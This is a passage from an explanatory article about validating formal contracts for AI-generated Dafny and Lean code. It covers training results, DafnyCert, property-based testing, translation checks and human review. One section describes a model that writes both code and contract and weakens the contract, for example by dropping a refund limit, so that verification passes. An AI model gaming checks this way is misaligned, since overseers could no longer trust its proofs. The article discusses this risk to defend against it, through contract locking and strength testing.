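For the next experiments, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a broader collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149. Training on these tasks was much harder. The average reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%.

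The thesis also reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1% on the filtered tasks, but the two figures come from different systems and measure different things. The 9.7% is the average reward, including partial credit, for a 7-billion-parameter system with one attempt per task. The 31.1% is the share of tasks verified within four attempts by a 30-billion-parameter system that received Dafny's error messages after each failure. Tan acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages. The second system's own improvement, from 5.4% of the held-out tasks verified before training to 31.1% after, is easier to interpret.

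### One author for code and contract

The contracts in Tan's study were fixed, and in the later run the model lost reward if it changed them. A model that writes both the code and the contract can leave the daily limit on refunds out of the contract if it can't prove that refunds stay within it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because retrying until Dafny accepts tends to select contracts that are easy to prove, and weak contracts are usually easier.

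A misreading shared by the code and the contract is just as hard to detect. Suppose the instructions allow "at most 50,000 a day" and the model writes both the code and the contract with a limit of 50,000 a day for each customer. The proof succeeds because the code matches the contract.

Someone other than the model should therefore write the contract, or at least lock it before the model starts on the code. Moon and Varshney mention a system called ATLAS that freezes contracts in this way, and Philipp's agents couldn't change the specifications that a human had reviewed. Locking a contract prevents it from being weakened later but doesn't fix one that was weak from the start.

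Several other remedies try to find the faults in an existing contract. They differ in what they can catch:

| Remedy | Too weak | Vacuous | Copied from the code | Missing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the code or the proof | Yes, if a wrong version passes | Yes, if the alteration affects the empty rule | No | Only if the original code has the property |
| Testing for a single allowed result | Yes | Contradictory preconditions, usually | No | Only if it leaves a choice of results |
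| Examples with expected results | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the expected results don't come from the code | Only with an example of it |
| Translation into English | Yes, if the description demands more | Contradictory preconditions, probably | Yes, if the description differs from the code | Only if the description includes it |
| Human review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer thinks of it |

### Looking for a wrong program that passes

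The most direct way to test a contract is to change the code and see whether Dafny still accepts it. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and in each case an incorrect program still verified. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and presents a tool that tries to prove either that the changed code meets the contract or that it does not.

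They define a contract's strength by the results it allows. For an input x, let A(x) be the set of results that satisfy the postcondition. The contract is strong if A(x) has exactly one element for every x that meets the precondition, and weak if A(x) has more than one for some such x. The safety contract for refunds is weak because, with 43,000 cents already spent, it allows all three verdicts for an amount of 6,000, and Deny or Escalate for −3,000.

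To prove that a contract is strong, DafnyCert calls the program twice with the same input. In simplified form, with `decide` rewritten as a method called `Decide`, the test is:

```
method CheckStrength(s: State, amount: int)
{
  var first := Decide(s, amount);
  var second := Decide(s, amount);
  assert first == second;
}
```

A method's body is hidden from its callers, so Dafny can prove the assertion only if the contract forces a single result.

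If this proof fails, the tool makes small changes to the body, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them alongside the original on up to 200 random inputs. If any version returns a different result from the original, this proves that the contract is weak. For refunds, the evidence could be a body that always returns Deny and the amount 6,000, for which the original returns Execute. Anyone can recheck this evidence with Dafny.

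DafnyCert also checks for contradictory preconditions by adding `assert false`, which Dafny can prove only if the assumptions contradict each other. The check misses any contradiction that the solver fails to find. It wouldn't detect PocketFlow's empty list either, because the preconditions there are consistent.

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. It settled 91.3% of them automatically, in less than a minute of computing time per method on average. For the rest, they used a language-model agent and a little manual work, and the same validator checked all the evidence. Only 587 of the contracts were strong, and the other 3,323 were weak.

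About 69% of the 431 weak contracts in one sample were satisfied by a body that only returned default values, much like a `decide` that always denies. One contract, for a program that counts the rungs missing from a ladder, required only a non-negative result, so a program that returned 0 passed even where the original returned 462.

Labels from language models were particularly unreliable. One benchmark included contracts that a model had written and that were labeled strong. Among those in single-method files, 252 of 359 (70.2%) were weak.

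These are benchmark exercises, so the figures may not carry over to industrial code. A weak contract can also be deliberate. The shop may not care whether an excessive refund gets Deny or Escalate. To make the refund contract strong, it would have to settle every case:

```
ensures v == Execute <==>
  0 < amount <= s.cap && s.spent + amount <= s.limit
ensures v == Deny <==> amount <= 0 || amount > s.cap
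```

This contract is almost the function's body in a different notation. For such a small function, a stronger contract is also more likely to be copied from the code. A contract copied from faulty code can be just as strong, and DafnyCert would certify it.

Counting how many altered programs Dafny rejects is easier than producing such evidence, but it's a poor substitute. Silva and colleagues tried this on 324 methods that the tool hadn't settled, and called a contract weak if Dafny accepted any altered version of the program. The verdicts were hardly better than chance, and their correlation with the true labels was 0.10. Most of the strong contracts were called weak because some alterations didn't change what the program did.

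### Checking a contract against examples

Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, starts from examples that consist of an input and the intended result. For the refund function, one example might be an amount of 6,000 with 43,000 already spent, and the intended verdict Execute. Each example leads to three checks:

- Admissibility: the input must meet the precondition.
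- Soundness: the contract must accept the intended result.
- Uniqueness: the contract must reject every other result.

The original safety contract passes the first two checks but fails the third, because it also allows Deny. The contract copied from faulty code passes all three on this example. It fails the soundness check on a second example, −3,000 with the intended verdict Deny, because it requires Execute. With the two contradictory preconditions, every example fails the admissibility check.

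`decide` can return only three verdicts, so a program can try them all. A function that returns a list has infinitely many possible results, so Sergey uses property-based testing, which generates random values and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. His example is a contract for sorting that requires the result to be in order and to contain every element of the input. For an empty input, the intended result is the empty list, but testing soon shows that the contract also accepts a list containing just 0, because it doesn't forbid extra elements.

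Random tests can't prove that a contract is strong, but Sergey prefers them in Lean because proofs are much slower there. The effort needed to prove dozens of examples in Dafny is enough for only three or four in Lean. Random testing flagged 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation as too weak. It works poorly on contracts that require some value to exist in an unlimited range, because no number of failed attempts can show that no such value exists.

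*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a Lean specification together with about ten examples. Another model call reviews the draft, and random tests follow. If the model has misread the task, the specification and the examples may both contain the misreading. However, people can check examples much more easily than Lean. A shop owner can see that a refund of −3,000 should get Deny without understanding the formulas.

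### Translating the contract back into English

When the shop has a description in English, a language model can help compare it with the formal contract. fernanda, in *New open tool*, calls the difference between the guarantee someone wanted and the guarantee a proof provides the "intent gap". Midspiral's claimcheck looks for this gap, and *lemmascript-claimcheck* applies it to annotated TypeScript. The programmer puts a description next to the contract:

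```
//@ contract Approves a refund exactly when it is positive
//@   and within both limits.
//@ ensures \result == "Execute" ==> 0 < amount && amount <= s.cap
//@ ensures \result == "Execute" ==> s.spent + amount <= s.limit
```

One model call, which is not given the description, translates the formal lines into English. It might produce "an approved refund is positive and within both limits". The tool then compares this translation with the description. Here it should find that the description also requires approval of every refund within the limits, which the formal contract doesn't.

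The tool reports one of three verdicts for each function. *Confirmed* means that the formal contract matches the description, *disputed* means that the contract guarantees less than the description says or something different, and *gap* means that the description has no formal contract. The tool doesn't check the proof, which is a separate step.

Hiding the description matters because a model that had seen it might read its meaning into the formal lines even if they didn't express it. But Midspiral does not report how often the verdicts are right, and both the translation and the comparison depend on a language model. The method is probably most useful for finding mismatches that a person can then examine.

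The comparison would also be unlikely to catch PocketFlow's empty list. The formal rule translates correctly as "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist", and a description would probably have the same wording. The fault is in the part of the model that never records anything, which leaves the list empty. If the description doesn't mention refunding an order twice, the comparison won't reveal the omission either.

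### Human review

A person could in principle find all four faults, but people also overlook weak contracts. In the other benchmark that Silva and colleagues studied, human annotators had judged whether each contract captured its task. Of the 185 they labelled strong, 19 (about 10%) turned out to be weak. This error rate is imprecise because some tasks may allow more than one correct result, but it suggests that careful reading alone isn't enough, even for short exercises.

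Evidence from tools can make a specification easier to review. A reviewer who might miss a missing condition in a formula can easily see that something is wrong when a program that denies every refund passes verification. The reviewer can also ask for the verdicts on the most important cases, such as amounts of −3,000, zero and exactly 10,000.

The effort needed depends on the contract. Tan mentions that a team of expert mathematicians once needed a month to translate just the statement of one advanced theorem into Lean. The refund contract is only a few lines long, and a reviewer could go through it with the shop's staff in an afternoon. People who handle complaints are more likely than a programmer to know that customers sometimes claim for the same order twice. To write the missing rule, the shop would then have to add the order number to the function's input and a record of past refunds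 to its state.
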